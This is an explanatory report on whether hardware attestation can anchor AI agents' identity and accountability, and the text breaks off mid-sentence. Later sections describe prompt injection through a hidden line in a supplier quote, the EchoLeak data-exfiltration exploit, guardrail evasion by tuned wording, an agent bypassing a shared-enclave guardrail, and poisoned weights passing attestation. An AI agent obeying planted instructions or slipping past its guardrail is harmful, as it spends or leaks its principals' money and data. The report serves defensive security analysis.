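# Can hardware attestation anchor the identity and accountability of AI agents?

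## What attestation proves and why agents might need it

Remote attestation lets one computer give another evidence of the software it is running. A chip in the first machine computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key that the software cannot read. The signed statement is called an attestation report, and whoever checks and acts on it is the relying party. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the internet standards body's description of the procedure, gives the example of a bank that refuses to transact with a system it cannot confirm is in a good state.

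Several proposals would apply this procedure to AI agents. An agent would provide evidence of its identity, the software and model it runs, and what it has promised, backed by a chip's signature. That evidence can be trusted only if the chip's key stays secret. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, notes that hardware attacks have leaked such keys.

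### Agents, credentials and copied keys

An AI agent is a program built around an AI model that takes actions as well as answering questions. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes four abilities that set agents apart from earlier AI systems. Agents can call outside tools and services, carry out multi-step plans without checking with a person between steps, hand subtasks to other agents, and read from and write to persistent storage. Nearly every outside service requires proof of permission, so an agent has to hold credentials, and an agent that buys things also needs a means of payment.

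Suppose a furniture maker uses an agent to keep its workshop supplied with plywood. The agent watches the stock, compares quotes, places orders of up to £5,000 and pays for them. It runs on a machine rented from a cloud company. The cloud company is the host, meaning the person or company that runs the machine. One seller, a timber wholesaler, ships before it is paid, so it wants to know who is ordering.

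The usual answer is an API key, a long string of characters that the seller issues to a customer and the customer's software sends with each request. The seller's computer checks that the string is on file. Anyone who copies the string can order plywood as the furniture maker, from any machine, until somebody notices and cancels it. The theft is easy to miss because the original key keeps working. Kurtz and Krawiecka call API keys a primary target of state-sponsored thieves because they last a long time and often give broad access. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, report that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys, which don't show which of a company's agents sent a request.

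A better scheme gives the agent a private key with which it signs each order, along with the time and the details. A thief who records one signed order cannot use it to place another. But the private key is a number in a computer's memory, and a thief who copies it can sign anything. The agent is just as easy to copy. Otsuka and colleagues point out that people can duplicate a program image or a set of model weights indefinitely, with no cryptographic difference between the copies.

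The wholesaler's worry contains four separate claims, which discussions of "agent identity" tend to run together:

- which agent this is, as opposed to a copy or an impostor
- what software and model it runs, including whatever code enforces the £5,000 limit
- what it has committed to, such as paying within thirty days
- who answers for it if the money never comes

An API key helps somewhat with the last of these, because it is usually tied to a customer account and a contract, but it doesn't help once somebody else has the key.

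### The argument for starting at the chip

The furniture maker could try to protect the agent's private key with more software, by encrypting the file that holds it, restricting who can log in and recording every access. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) states the standard objection: "Security is only as strong as the layers below it." The paper is from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group of chip makers, cloud providers and software developers.

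In the plywood case, the agent runs on an operating system inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others. A program called the hypervisor manages the virtual machines, and firmware starts the hypervisor. On an ordinary machine, each layer can read and change the layers above it. Encrypting the private key doesn't prevent theft, because the agent has to decrypt the key to sign an order, and the key is then readable in memory. A cloud employee who controls the hypervisor can copy it at that moment. The furniture maker's access log can't record the theft because it runs above the hypervisor.

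So the Consortium wants protection to start at the lowest possible layer, in the silicon. According to its 2022 analysis, a customer would no longer have to trust operating system and device driver vendors, peripheral makers, or the service provider and its administrators.

The Confidential Computing Consortium considers attestation more pressing for agents because they hold more secrets and nobody watches them step by step. The US standards agency NIST (2026) asked for comments on agent security in January 2026. The Consortium's *CCC response to NIST-2025-0035* predicts that, as agents begin to pay for services, attackers will target the wallet keys and signing keys in their memory. It recommends replacing static API keys with identities that are issued after attestation and last seconds to minutes. A separate key service would release payment credentials only to software that had passed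 attestation. Agents would also verify one another's code before sharing a secret, so that a compromised agent could not simply persuade another to reveal one. The Consortium's *Securing the Agentic Future* says this approach offers "technical guarantees rather than mere contractual assurances". Martinez, in *Agentic AI Security is moving fast. Here’s where to start*, calls attestation the "architectural trust anchor" for systems that operate without human oversight, and extends the argument to the graphics processors that run models.

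This criticism of software controls seems right. The main way around it is homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it. In its 2022 comparison, the Consortium rated that method as slow and noted that it cannot by itself show that the correct program ran. The argument also applies to the chip, because if the chip's own protection fails, every layer above it fails too. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who compromises the attestation key, or the factory process that installs it, can forge evidence.

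The Consortium's formal aim is also more modest than its advocacy. It wants to ensure that an attack by the machine's owner is not "economically or logically viable", and it concedes that nation states and some academic institutions may weigh the costs differently. Whether that protection is enough for agents depends a good deal on how much an attacker gains from breaking one chip.

### The host as adversary

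An enclave, which the industry calls a "trusted execution environment", is a part of a computer that hardware isolates from the machine's operator. Using enclaves with attestation is called "confidential computing". Three enclave products and one simpler chip come up repeatedly in proposals for agents.

Intel SGX isolates part of a single program, so developers have to split their software into protected and unprotected parts. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP each isolate a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, which can run existing software largely unchanged. The Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, stores keys and signs fingerprints that other components supply, but it cannot run the agent or check on its own whether those fingerprints are accurate.

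A threat model lists the attackers and kinds of access that a product claims to protect against. For confidential virtual machines, the main attacker is the host, including all its system software. Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, assumes a cloud provider that may run a malicious hypervisor, attach malicious devices, misconfigure the machine, or start the customer's software from an altered image. Similarly, for TDX, Intel trusts the processor and a few pieces of its own code, but not the hypervisor, the boot firmware, the attached devices or the platform's administrator. Reshetova and Bilbao, in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, describe a "potentially misbehaving host" and see value in trusting less code even when the operator is honest.

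The host still has considerable power over the plywood agent. It can switch the agent off, deny it processor time or hold back its messages, and no product discussed here claims to prevent that. It can also give the agent a false time, which matters if a quote expires at noon. If the protection works, the host cannot read the private key or change the spending limit unnoticed.

Sources differ on how far enclaves protect against physical access. The Confidential Computing Consortium's 2022 analysis counts "anyone else with physical access to the hardware" among the parties an enclave should keep out. It includes monitoring of the wires between processor and memory in its scope, and excludes only long or invasive attacks on the chip. ANSSI, however, finds that vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from their security targets. Intel's paper on TDX claims protection against several kinds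 of memory tampering, but says that TDX does not defend against someone who physically replays old memory contents. The Consortium's later *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) tells customers that the technology depends partly on the physical security of the data centre.

That is reasonable to depend on when the host is a large cloud company with guards and cameras. It is much less reasonable when the furniture maker runs the agent on a server in its own back office, because the host is then the buyer, who can open the case and may have a motive to cheat the seller. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) observes that attestation carries no information about who operates the machine, so the seller cannot tell the two situations apart from the report alone.

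ANSSI regards confidential computing as a useful extra layer and the only hardware protection on the market against a rogue administrator, but not as secure enough against an administrator who mounts a targeted, active attack. It advises customers who fear such an attack to change provider or use their own guarded hardware. A seller dealing with a stranger's agent can do neither, because the buyer picks the machine.

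### Attestation step by step

Here is how the plywood agent, running on an AMD machine, would attest to the wholesaler. The details follow Powell, except for the exchange with the wholesaler, which is invented for this example.

1. The host loads the agent's virtual machine into memory, page by page, and the chip's security processor adds each page to a running hash. A cryptographic hash is a short number computed from data in such a way that nobody can feasibly find different data that give the same number. Slightly simplified, the rule is LD ← Hash(LD ‖ page ‖ metadata), where LD is the hash so far and ‖ means "joined to". The value after the last page is the measurement. If the host had altered the £5,000 limit in the loaded code, the measurement would come out different.

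2. The seller sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once.

3. The agent creates a new pair of keys inside the enclave, one private and one public. It then asks the chip for a report. The report has a 64-byte field that the software may fill as it likes and that AMD's firmware does not interpret. The agent fills it with a hash of the nonce and the new public key.

4. The chip assembles the report, which contains the measurement, the 64 bytes, the chip's identifier, the versions of its firmware and some settings, and signs it with the attestation key. The chip derives this key from a secret unique to itself combined with its firmware versions, so a firmware update can produce a new key. AMD certifies the key through a chain: a root certificate vouches for an intermediate one, which vouches for the chip.

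5. The seller checks the report and, if it passes, accepts orders signed with the agent's new private key.

Attestation for Intel's TDX relies partly on SGX. The processor first produces a report that only software on the same machine can check, and a small SGX enclave written by Intel then converts it into a signed one that outsiders can verify.

Each part of the seller's check rules out a different problem. Following the signatures back to AMD's root certificate rules out a report that someone made up on an ordinary computer. Comparing the measurement with an expected value rules out a genuine enclave running the wrong program. ANSSI notes that without this comparison, the signature shows only that some enclave produced a report.

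The seller next has to check the patch level and reject versions below a threshold that the vendor publishes, because a chip with a known flaw still has a genuine key and still signs. When a new flaw turns up, the vendor issues a fix, arranges for new attestation keys and marks unpatched machines as out of date. This process is called TCB recovery, after the trusted computing base, which is the set of parts whose failure would break the protection.

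The nonce shows that the chip signed after the seller asked, which stops the host from presenting an old report. It establishes the time only roughly, and Birkholz and colleagues point out that a machine's state may change immediately after it produces the evidence. The public key in the report ties the later conversation to the enclave, but this link is hard to get right. In its submission to NIST, the Consortium concedes that existing protocols for joining attestation to an encrypted connection vary significantly in quality, with known replay, relay and diversion attacks.

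A timber wholesaler will probably not check attestation reports itself. Birkholz and colleagues describe a separate party, the verifier, that checks them for others. The seller can forward each report to the verifier, like an employer requesting a background check, or the agent can obtain a signed result once and show it to many sellers, like a passport. The second option is convenient for an agent that shops around, but each seller then has to decide how old a result it will accept. Either way, the seller also has to trust the verifier.

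### What a valid report tells the seller

If every check passes and nobody has broken the chip, the wholesaler has good evidence that a particular private key belongs to software with a particular measurement, running on a genuine AMD processor with current patches.

This evidence shows directly what software the agent runs, but its scope is limited. A measurement is a number, and it is useful to the seller only if the seller, or someone it trusts, knows which source code produces that number and has read the code. The measurement may also cover less than the seller expects. According to the Consortium's 2026 paper, a common arrangement measures the virtual machine's image but not the applications inside it, and an administrator who can log in may change things afterwards without altering the measurement. A stricter design in the same paper also measures the application and disables logins,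 but attestation still will not detect a successful break-in after launch.

Verifying which model the agent uses requires further evidence. If the agent loads its model weights from a disk after launch, the launch measurement covers them only if the measured code checks their hash before using them. If the agent sends its questions to a model on somebody else's servers, the report covers only the program that sends them, not the model that answers them. Even the correct model can place a foolish order. Otsuka and colleagues stress that the same model can give different outputs to the same input, and that hidden instructions in a web page can redirect an agent that has just authenticated successfully. A spending limit in ordinary measured code is much better evidence for the wholesaler than one written into the model's instructions, because the code enforces the limit whatever the model decides.

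A measurement shows what code an agent runs but doesn't identify the agent. Ten copies of the plywood agent started from the same image all have the same measurement, and the key pair tells them apart. If the measured code creates the private key inside the enclave and never exports it, a thief can't copy it without breaking the enclave, so attestation solves the problem of the copied API key. But the seller can't tell from a new key whose agent holds it. Somebody has to record that the key belongs to the furniture maker's purchasing agent, and update the record when the agent restarts with a new one. Birkholz and colleagues make the same point about office laptops. A company that attests machines before letting them onto its network wants to admit only the laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer.

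The agent can commit to a purchase by signing "forty sheets, payment within thirty days" with its enclave key, or by having the chip include a hash of those terms in a new report. The wholesaler can later show that this software made this promise, but that doesn't ensure payment. If the measured code controls the money and will release it only to the wholesaler, the wholesaler has something close to a guarantee that the agent will not divert it. If the money sits in an ordinary bank account, the furniture maker can empty the account before the payment is due. In both cases, the host can turn the machine off before the payment goes out.

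An attestation report gives the least evidence about who is responsible for the agent. AMD's format lets the owner of a virtual machine sign its expected measurement in advance. The report then includes a hash of the owner's key, so a seller can tie the software to whoever holds that key. But the seller can't learn from the report that the holder is a furniture maker with an address and a bank balance. Otsuka and colleagues note that agents have no legal personhood, and they found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents. A seller with an unpaid invoice needs a person or company to pursue. It therefore needs a mandate in which the furniture maker names the agent's key, accepts responsibility for the agent's orders up to £5,000 and sets an expiry date. It also needs some reason to believe that the furniture maker signed the mandate. If the purchasing agent hands the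 job to a second agent, the seller needs the same evidence for that step. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard for tracing such a chain back to the person who started it.

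## A registry that ties agent identities to physical chips

The plywood seller needs somebody to keep a record of which key belongs to which agent. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a worldwide registry for this and ties its stronger identities to physical security chips. The chips are meant to counter Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many separate identities. If new identities are free, a buyer whom the seller has banned can come back under another name, or order under a thousand names at once. Under this proposal, an attacker would need another piece of hardware for each extra chip-backed identity.

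The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the IETF, the body behind many internet standards. The latest version, 05, dates from 27 October 2026 and expires on 30 April 2027. It is an individual submission without IETF endorsement. Its intended status was standards track in April but "Experimental" by May. Drake also operates 1id.com, the only registrar listed in the draft, and both of the listed services that accept its identities. The design is one person's work and its implementation is in beta, but it is detailed enough to test.

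### Who runs the registry

Drake borrows its division of labour from the internet's domain name system. A governance authority sets policy, accredits the other organisations and keeps a list of the chip makers whose certificates it accepts. A registry operator runs the central database. Competing registrars check the agents' hardware, enter the results in the database and issue credentials.

The single registry operator is a recent change. The May version allowed several operators with separate registries, and any company with a domain name could run its own. *Hardware Attestation for Email Sender Verification* (Drake, 2026), a companion draft from April, let one device enrol with many issuers and left recipients to spot the duplicates. One chip could therefore back an identity in every registry. The October version prevents this with a single index of chips, so everyone now depends on whoever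 runs it. An interim operator is to fill in until the governance authority exists.

Drake sorts identities into five tiers, according to the evidence behind their keys:

| Tier | What holds the key | Does a second identity need a second device? |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | A physical TPM, either a separate chip or firmware in the processor | Yes |
| Portable | A smart card or USB security key with a certificate from its maker | Yes |
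| Enclave | A protected part of a processor, such as Apple's Secure Enclave | No |
| Virtual | A TPM simulated by a hypervisor, or a cloud key service | No |
| Declared | Ordinary software | No |

Enclaves rank below TPMs here because a device's owner can delete an enclave key and generate another at will. On Apple machines, Drake's registrar doesn't verify that the key is in the enclave. It accepts the first key it receives, and a software key could produce the same exchange.

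An agent with no hardware can still join at the declared tier by proving that it holds a private key. In the May version, Drake suggested a limit of about twenty such enrolments per internet address per hour. The October version gives no number, but under it registrars should limit enrolments and the registry operator must enforce its own limits. The agent gets a permanent identifier like any other agent, but its tokens are labelled "declared", and each seller decides whether to accept them. If the agent later moves up to a TPM, it must permanently give up the software key, because a thief could otherwise use that weaker key to take over the stronger identity.

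### How a registrar checks a TPM

Suppose the furniture maker runs its purchasing agent on an office server with a TPM. The TPM holds a secret seed, from which it derives a key pair called the endorsement key, and the manufacturer has signed a certificate for the public half. In Drake's October version, enrolment goes roughly like this:

1. The registrar checks the certificate against the list of accepted manufacturers. It refuses this tier to any TPM that it knows to be virtual.

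2. It encrypts a random secret with the endorsement public key. Only the TPM with the matching private key can decrypt it, and the TPM doesn't reveal the result to the software on the server. The TPM then uses this secret to authenticate its replies.

3. The registrar has the TPM derive the endorsement key again from its seed, and compares the result with the certificate. A TPM may hold certified keys of several types, and without this step its owner could collect an identity for each.

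4. It has the TPM create a signing key that cannot be exported. The agent will use this key from now on.

5. The registrar hashes the endorsement public key and sends the hash to the registry operator. If the hash already belongs to another identity, enrolment fails. Otherwise the operator reserves it permanently and gives the agent an identifier made of twenty random consonants.

Drake's own registrar still uses an older proof. The new one has run only as a proof of concept, on four TPMs.

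Before each dealing with the wholesaler, the agent signs a fresh challenge from the registrar and receives an access token in a standard web format (an OAuth 2.0 JWT). The token is a small signed file containing the agent's identifier, the intended recipient, the tier, the public half of the agent's signing key and an expiry time, typically five minutes away. The agent then signs its order with the private half of that key, which is held in the TPM. The wholesaler looks up which registrar is currently responsible for the identifier, checks that registrar's signature on the token, and uses the public key in the token to check the signature on the order.

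A thief who copies the token can't use it from another machine, which solves the problem of the copied API key without an enclave. Malware on the furniture maker's own server could still use the TPM to sign orders, as Drake concedes. The wholesaler usually doesn't see the manufacturer's certificate, so it has to trust that the registrar checked it.

### What a thousand identities cost

In the spring, Drake claimed that "creating N fake identities requires purchasing N physical devices". The October version restricts the claim to the sovereign and portable tiers, and even there it no longer promises a fixed ratio of identities to devices. An owner can give a TPM a new seed, and the resulting key counts as new if the manufacturer certifies it. Drake now relies on identities being "costly to obtain and accountable once used".

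In the companion draft, Drake estimates that a hardware identity costs $20 to $2,000, compared with one to ten cents for a phone-verified account and $1 to $10 for a domain name. The bottom of the range matters most, because an attacker will buy the cheapest hardware that qualifies. If that hardware costs c, then N identities cost N × c. The table below uses made-up prices to show how much c can vary.

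| Route | Tier | Cost per identity | Cost of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New USB security key | Portable | £25 | £25,000 |
| Used computer, bought for £60 and resold for £45 | Sovereign | £15 | £15,000 |
| Physical server, rented for an hour | Sovereign | £2 | £2,000 |
| Virtual TPM | Virtual | 5p | £50 |
| Software key | Declared | About nothing | About nothing |

Resale works because the registry's permanent reservation only stops the chip from backing another identity. The computer otherwise works as well as before, so most buyers won't care. Renting works because a fraud that takes an hour needs the chip for only an hour. But the provider has to give customers access to a real TPM, and each server can back only one identity, whoever rents it, so the attacker needs a thousand different servers. Renting is also risky for honest customers. Drake notes that whoever holds a device can sign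 with its key, so the next customer could act as the previous customer's agent unless that customer had disabled the key.

These costs deter abuse only if they exceed what someone can earn from an identity before sellers block it. Suppose a spammer makes a tenth of a penny per message and gets blocked after 500 messages. Each identity earns the spammer 50p, so even the £2 route loses money. But a cheat who pays £25 for a security key, orders £1,200 of plywood on credit and disappears is still £1,175 ahead. To make this unprofitable through hardware costs alone, the wholesaler would have to keep a new customer's credit below the price of the cheapest device it accepts. If that device costs £2, the limit would be too low for a useful plywood order.

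The argument therefore works for spam, the companion draft's subject, but not for trade credit. The wholesaler could instead extend credit only after months of paid orders, which makes a usable identity slow and expensive to build, but that works with software keys too. Drake similarly wrote in May that a software-only identity with years of good behaviour deserves more trust than a new one with a TPM.

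A criminal who already controls other people's computers can use their TPMs for free, but honest companies have to pay for extra identities. A firm with 300 agents on one server would normally get one sovereign identity for the machine. Giving the other 299 agents separate hardware-backed identities would take 299 security keys, which would cost £7,475 at the price above.

The calculation also holds only if registrars are honest. A corrupt one could label software keys as TPMs and make up random hashes for them, and the central index would accept these because no two would match. The cost per identity at the highest tier would then fall to almost nothing. Drake acknowledges that the index "does not bound the damage from a dishonest Registrar" and relies instead on audits and the threat of losing accreditation.

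### When a key leaves the chip

An attacker who extracts all the secrets from one TPM gains no additional identities, because every copy of the endorsement key has the same hash, which the registry has already assigned. The sums in the table therefore stay the same. But the attacker can make unlimited copies of that one identity, and anyone with the extracted signing key can order plywood as the furniture maker from any machine. Losing a manufacturer's certificate-signing key would be much worse, because a thief could use it to certify any number of TPMs that don't exist.

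In their 2019 paper TPM-Fail, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues recovered elliptic-curve signing keys from Intel's firmware TPM and from a certified STMicroelectronics chip. They only had to run software on the target machine, and recovering an Intel key took 4 to 20 minutes. In one test they recovered a server's key over a network in about five hours. Intel released firmware updates, and STMicroelectronics produced a corrected version of its product.

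Jacob, Werling and colleagues published faulTPM in 2023. With a few hours of physical access, they obtained the complete internal state of AMD's firmware TPM on two generations of processor. AMD responded that its processor protections typically don't cover physical attacks, and pointed to improvements in future products.

TPM-Fail is the smaller problem for the registry. It has a fix, and the October version uses RSA keys, which TPM-Fail didn't recover. faulTPM is more serious because the sovereign tier treats firmware TPMs and separate chips alike, and the token doesn't show the seller which kind the agent has. In the spring, Drake wrote that a hardware key "cannot be extracted, cloned, or transferred". The October wording, "strong extraction resistance", is more accurate given these attacks.

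Under Drake's proposal, if the governance authority decides that a product is no longer safe, the affected identities keep working but can't present their hardware tier until they requalify. This resembles the TCB recovery that chip vendors run, except that it depends on an authority that nobody has set up.

Needing a few hours of physical access is a serious obstacle for a thief, but not for the furniture maker, who owns the server. An owner might want to clone an agent that was certified on condition that it stay on one machine. Drake offers a permanent lock for such cases, with surgical robots as the example, but an owner who extracted the key could get around it.

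### Where the key came from

Microsoft's *ADR 0010* (2026) instead addresses how a relying party can tell whether an agent's signing key was ever exposed on the host's disk. It is an architecture decision record, a short document that sets out a design choice, for the company's agent governance toolkit. It is dated 26 April 2026 and has the status "proposed". Agents in the toolkit already sign with their own keys, but someone who breaks into the host can copy a key from disk.

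A key in this design has one of three origins. A "local" key is an ordinary software key and gets no extra trust. A "tee_generated" key is generated inside an enclave, and attestation ties its public half to that enclave. An "skr" key is stored in a cloud key service, which releases it to an AMD SEV-SNP confidential virtual machine only after an attestation service has checked the machine's report. Microsoft prefers "skr" keys for production on its own cloud, although it rates generation inside the enclave as the stronger guarantee of where the key resides.

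To stop a host from passing off another agent's report, the agent includes a hash in its own. Leaving out the length markers, the formula is:

SHA-256(fixed label ‖ agent identifier ‖ challenge identifier ‖ nonce ‖ hash of public key)

A verifier can recompute this value and reject a report that belongs to another agent, key or conversation. Operators can require an enclave-held key for sensitive actions and let other agents use local keys. Microsoft warns that a system configured to require an enclave must not silently fall back to a local key, because the relying party would then be trusting protection that isn't there.

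The wholesaler learns from Drake's token what kind of hardware holds the agent's key, but nothing about the software around it. Microsoft's design adds evidence about the virtual machine's image and the platform's patch level, but it doesn't limit how many identities an operator can create. An operator can start a thousand confidential virtual machines on a few servers and give each its own key. The key service could also release the same key to several machines if they all satisfy its policy. A seller that wants to check an agent's software and make extra identities expensive would need to combine the two designs. It would also depend on SEV-SNP, which researchers broke with software alone in 2025 and 2026.

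### A chip stays put and an agent doesn't

A TPM identifies a particular server, but the purchasing agent is software that the furniture maker can move, copy or update. Each of these changes raises a different problem.

Drake handles moves to new hardware best. When the furniture maker buys a new server, the old TPM's key signs a request to add the new TPM, which goes through full enrolment before the old one is retired. The agent keeps its identifier and trading history. If a fire destroys the old server and the furniture maker has enrolled no backup device, nobody can use the identity again. This is deliberate, because otherwise a thief could claim to have lost the device and enrol a new one.

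Copying is a harder problem because two copies of the agent on one server can sign with the same TPM key, and the wholesaler can't tell them apart. Copies on ten servers can also share an identity, since Drake lets many chips back one identity to add capacity. The registry is meant to identify an "independently accountable actor" rather than every running program. That is reasonable for a company with ten interchangeable purchasing agents, but if each copy enforces its own £5,000 limit, the wholesaler could receive £50,000 of orders from what looks like one agent.

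The two designs differ most in how they handle updates. If the furniture maker swaps the model or replaces the whole program, the registry entry stays the same, because Drake excludes software, model and behaviour from what an identity covers. Whatever program uses the key next therefore inherits the good record that a careful agent built up. In the SEV-SNP design, a policy that checks the measurement will reject a changed virtual machine image until the operator updates the expected value. The registry is more convenient for a seller that trusts the company, but a seller that trusts only particular code will want the SEV-SNP design.

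The registry does little to identify the company behind an agent. The May version of Drake's record had an optional field for the operator's email address. The October version bars operator contact details from the record and lets registrars decide whether to collect them. Drake designed the system to work for agents with no human operator. The wholesaler therefore can't use the permanent identifier alone to find out whom to chase for an unpaid invoice. No one can revoke an identity as a punishment, although sellers may refuse to deal with it.

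## Proving which guardrail and which model produced an answer

Microsoft's design lets a relying party verify which virtual machine image surrounds an agent's key, but not whether a test ran on a particular answer. The furniture maker could advertise an agent that tests every order against the £5,000 limit, then switch the test off in a busy week. Developers call such a test a guardrail, meaning software that inspects an agent's inputs, actions or answers and blocks those that break a rule. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses an enclave to give users evidence that a particular guardrail ran before the agent gave a particular answer.

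### A public guardrail around a private agent

The furniture maker could publish its whole agent, so that anyone could compute the expected measurement. But the agent's instructions might include the highest price it will pay for plywood, which the furniture maker would rather not show to a seller. Jin and colleagues get around this by splitting the software into a public wrapper program, which contains the guardrail, and the private agent. Applied to the plywood order, their design works like this:

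1. The host starts the wrapper in an enclave, and the platform records its measurement. The wrapper is open source, so the wholesaler, or someone it trusts, can compute the same value.

2. The furniture maker loads its private agent into the running enclave. This doesn't change the measurement.

3. The wholesaler sends a quote. The wrapper passes it to the agent, and the guardrail checks the quote, any tools the agent tries to use and the order it writes.

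4. The wrapper requests an attestation report that contains Hash(x, r), where x is the quote and r is the order.

5. The wholesaler recomputes the hash, compares the measurement with the expected value and checks the signature.

The hash is convincing only together with the measurement, which identifies the public code as the code that ran. That code requests a report on an order only after the guardrail has approved the order.

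One weakness is that the agent and the guardrail share an enclave. Jin and colleagues warn that an agent able to run arbitrary commands there might bypass the guardrail, and they suggest keeping only prompts and other non-executable text private. That would suit a purchasing agent whose only secrets are its prices, but not a developer who also wants to keep the agent's code private.

### Trials on Amazon's servers

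Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and chats with people on its owner's behalf. They ran the system in Nitro Enclaves, an Amazon product in which Amazon, rather than a chip maker, vouches for the report. The agent could reach a language model only through a small server inside the enclave, so all of that traffic went through the guardrail. For the guardrail, they tried both Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, a program that searches the web to check factual claims.

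Verification failed, as it should, in every trial that changed a line of the guardrail's code (10 trials), a random byte of the report (100), or the response shown to the user (100). This confirms that the implementation hashes and checks the right things. The trials didn't include an attack on the enclave or an attempt to get harmful text past the guardrail.

They also measured the delay:

| Step | In the enclave | Without it | Added time |
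|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 547 ms | 421 ms | 30% |
| Agent's response in the safety test | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 28% |
| Agent's response in the fact-checking test | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 25% |
| Producing a report | 98 ms | – | – |
| Checking a report | 5 ms | – | – |

The percentages are rough because response times varied a lot between requests, but a buyer of plywood would hardly notice an extra second.

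The hourly cost rose 18.5-fold, from $0.0104 to $0.192. The first price is for a very small machine and the second is for a much larger one, which the enclave needed because the whole guardrail program and its operating system have to fit in memory. A developer who already rents the larger size would see a much smaller increase. Even with the full increase, the bill would be about $140 a month instead of $8, which is small for a company that makes large purchases but considerable for a hobbyist running a chatbot.

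Jin and colleagues also ran a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, where users could ask the agent for a report. That report covers the agent's response but not the user's message, so a signed "yes, we accept" could be presented as the answer to a different price quote. Anyone using the system for orders would need the full version, which includes both the message and the response in the hash.

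### Correct code and bad answers

In these tests, Llama Guard caught 54% of the unsafe texts, and 59% of the texts it flagged were actually unsafe. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of these two figures, was 0.56 out of 1. A user with a valid report would therefore know that the answer had passed a filter, but that filter missed nearly half of the unsafe texts it was tested on.

Because the guardrail has to be public, a malicious developer can privately try different wordings until one gets through, rather than rely on chance. Jin and colleagues describe a financial news agent that presents a valid proof along with misleading advice, and they warn against advertising proof of execution as proof of safety. They propose that users insist on guardrails that the research community has tested and recommends.

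Clever wording doesn't get around a fixed rule such as the £5,000 limit, so proof that a rule ran is much more useful for fixed rules than for rules that call for judgement.

An honest developer's agent can also go wrong without any change to its code. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) traces this to how agents make decisions. In an ordinary online service, the program decides what to do with the data, whereas an agent relies on a language model to choose which tools to use based on all the text it receives. The model can't reliably distinguish the owner's instructions from those someone else has planted in a document.

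Suppose a dishonest seller hides a line in a quote, stating that the buyer has approved marine plywood at £80 a sheet. The agent reads it and orders sixty sheets for £4,800. The order is under the limit, every program is the one the wholesaler expected, and the report is valid. This attack is called prompt injection. Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which one malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out sensitive data without any action by the user. An enclave stops the host from reading the agent's memory, but it doesn't stop the agent from sending the contents to someone else. Model weights that an attacker poisoned during training will also pass attestation as long as their hash matches.

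Recording what the agent read would at least help auditors afterwards. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes this for public agencies that use a model to help score grant proposals. An applicant might hide instructions in white text, so the software would remove invisible content, record what it found, and store hashes of both the original file and the cleaned version. An auditor could then check which text the model had received. Visible instructions could still sway the model, and Bicakci writes that attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision".

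### Which model answered

In the OpenClaw trials, the agent's answers came from GPT-5.1, which ran on an outside service. Llama Guard also ran outside the enclave, through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to model providers. The attestation report could therefore show that the wrapper had requested Llama Guard's verdict from OpenRouter and acted on the reply, but not that Llama Guard had produced that reply. Jin and colleagues note that the wrapper can check the outside service's certificate. This confirms which company replied, but the user still has to trust that company about which model produced the answer.

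Companies that sell access to models have a reason to cheat. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe a provider that charges for a large model and secretly runs a smaller one, or a quantised copy, which stores the weights at lower precision and is cheaper to run. They tested whether customers could detect this from the answers alone:

- Trained classifiers could tell a quantised model from the original only about half the time, no better than a coin toss. In earlier work, similar classifiers had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy.
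- Asking the model for its name did not work reliably, because the provider can instruct it to call itself Llama.
- A statistical comparison of answers lost its power when the provider substituted a quantised model for only a fifth of requests. It then raised the alarm about 5% of the time, which is the false alarm rate the test allowed for an honest provider.
- Comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to each word was more sensitive. But the customer needs a copy of the genuine model for comparison, and the provider can simply withhold the probabilities.

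A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

Model substitution seems to be common among unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without authorization. They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers, and tested 24 offerings from three of them. Eleven of the 24 failed a test that compares answers with the known patterns of the advertised model. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. They treat a match with a different model as supporting evidence of substitution, not proof, and don't extend their results to the other 14 services.

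Researchers are still improving these tests. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) evaluates one on 16 models from 10 families and estimates what share of requests a reseller has diverted. Such tests are useful because they need no cooperation from the seller, but they assess a service over many requests, while the wholesaler wants to know which model wrote a single order.

### From a hash of the weights to the graphics processor

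To prove which model produced an answer, measured code would have to hash the model's weights and include the hash in an attestation report. Large models run on graphics processors, which would need their own protection and attestation.

Cai and colleagues describe how to build such a service. A confidential virtual machine starts from a measured operating system core, which checks the contents of the disk, including the program that runs the model. That program is open source and hashes the weights. If the model is public, anyone can compute the expected hash. If it is proprietary, customers can only confirm that the same model name always has the same hash. They would notice a later substitution, but they would have to trust the provider about what the original model was.

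The graphics processor is a separate device, and the host controls the connection to it. NVIDIA added confidential computing to its H100 processors to deal with this, but it has published few details. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the system from patents, open-source drivers and experiments. In outline:

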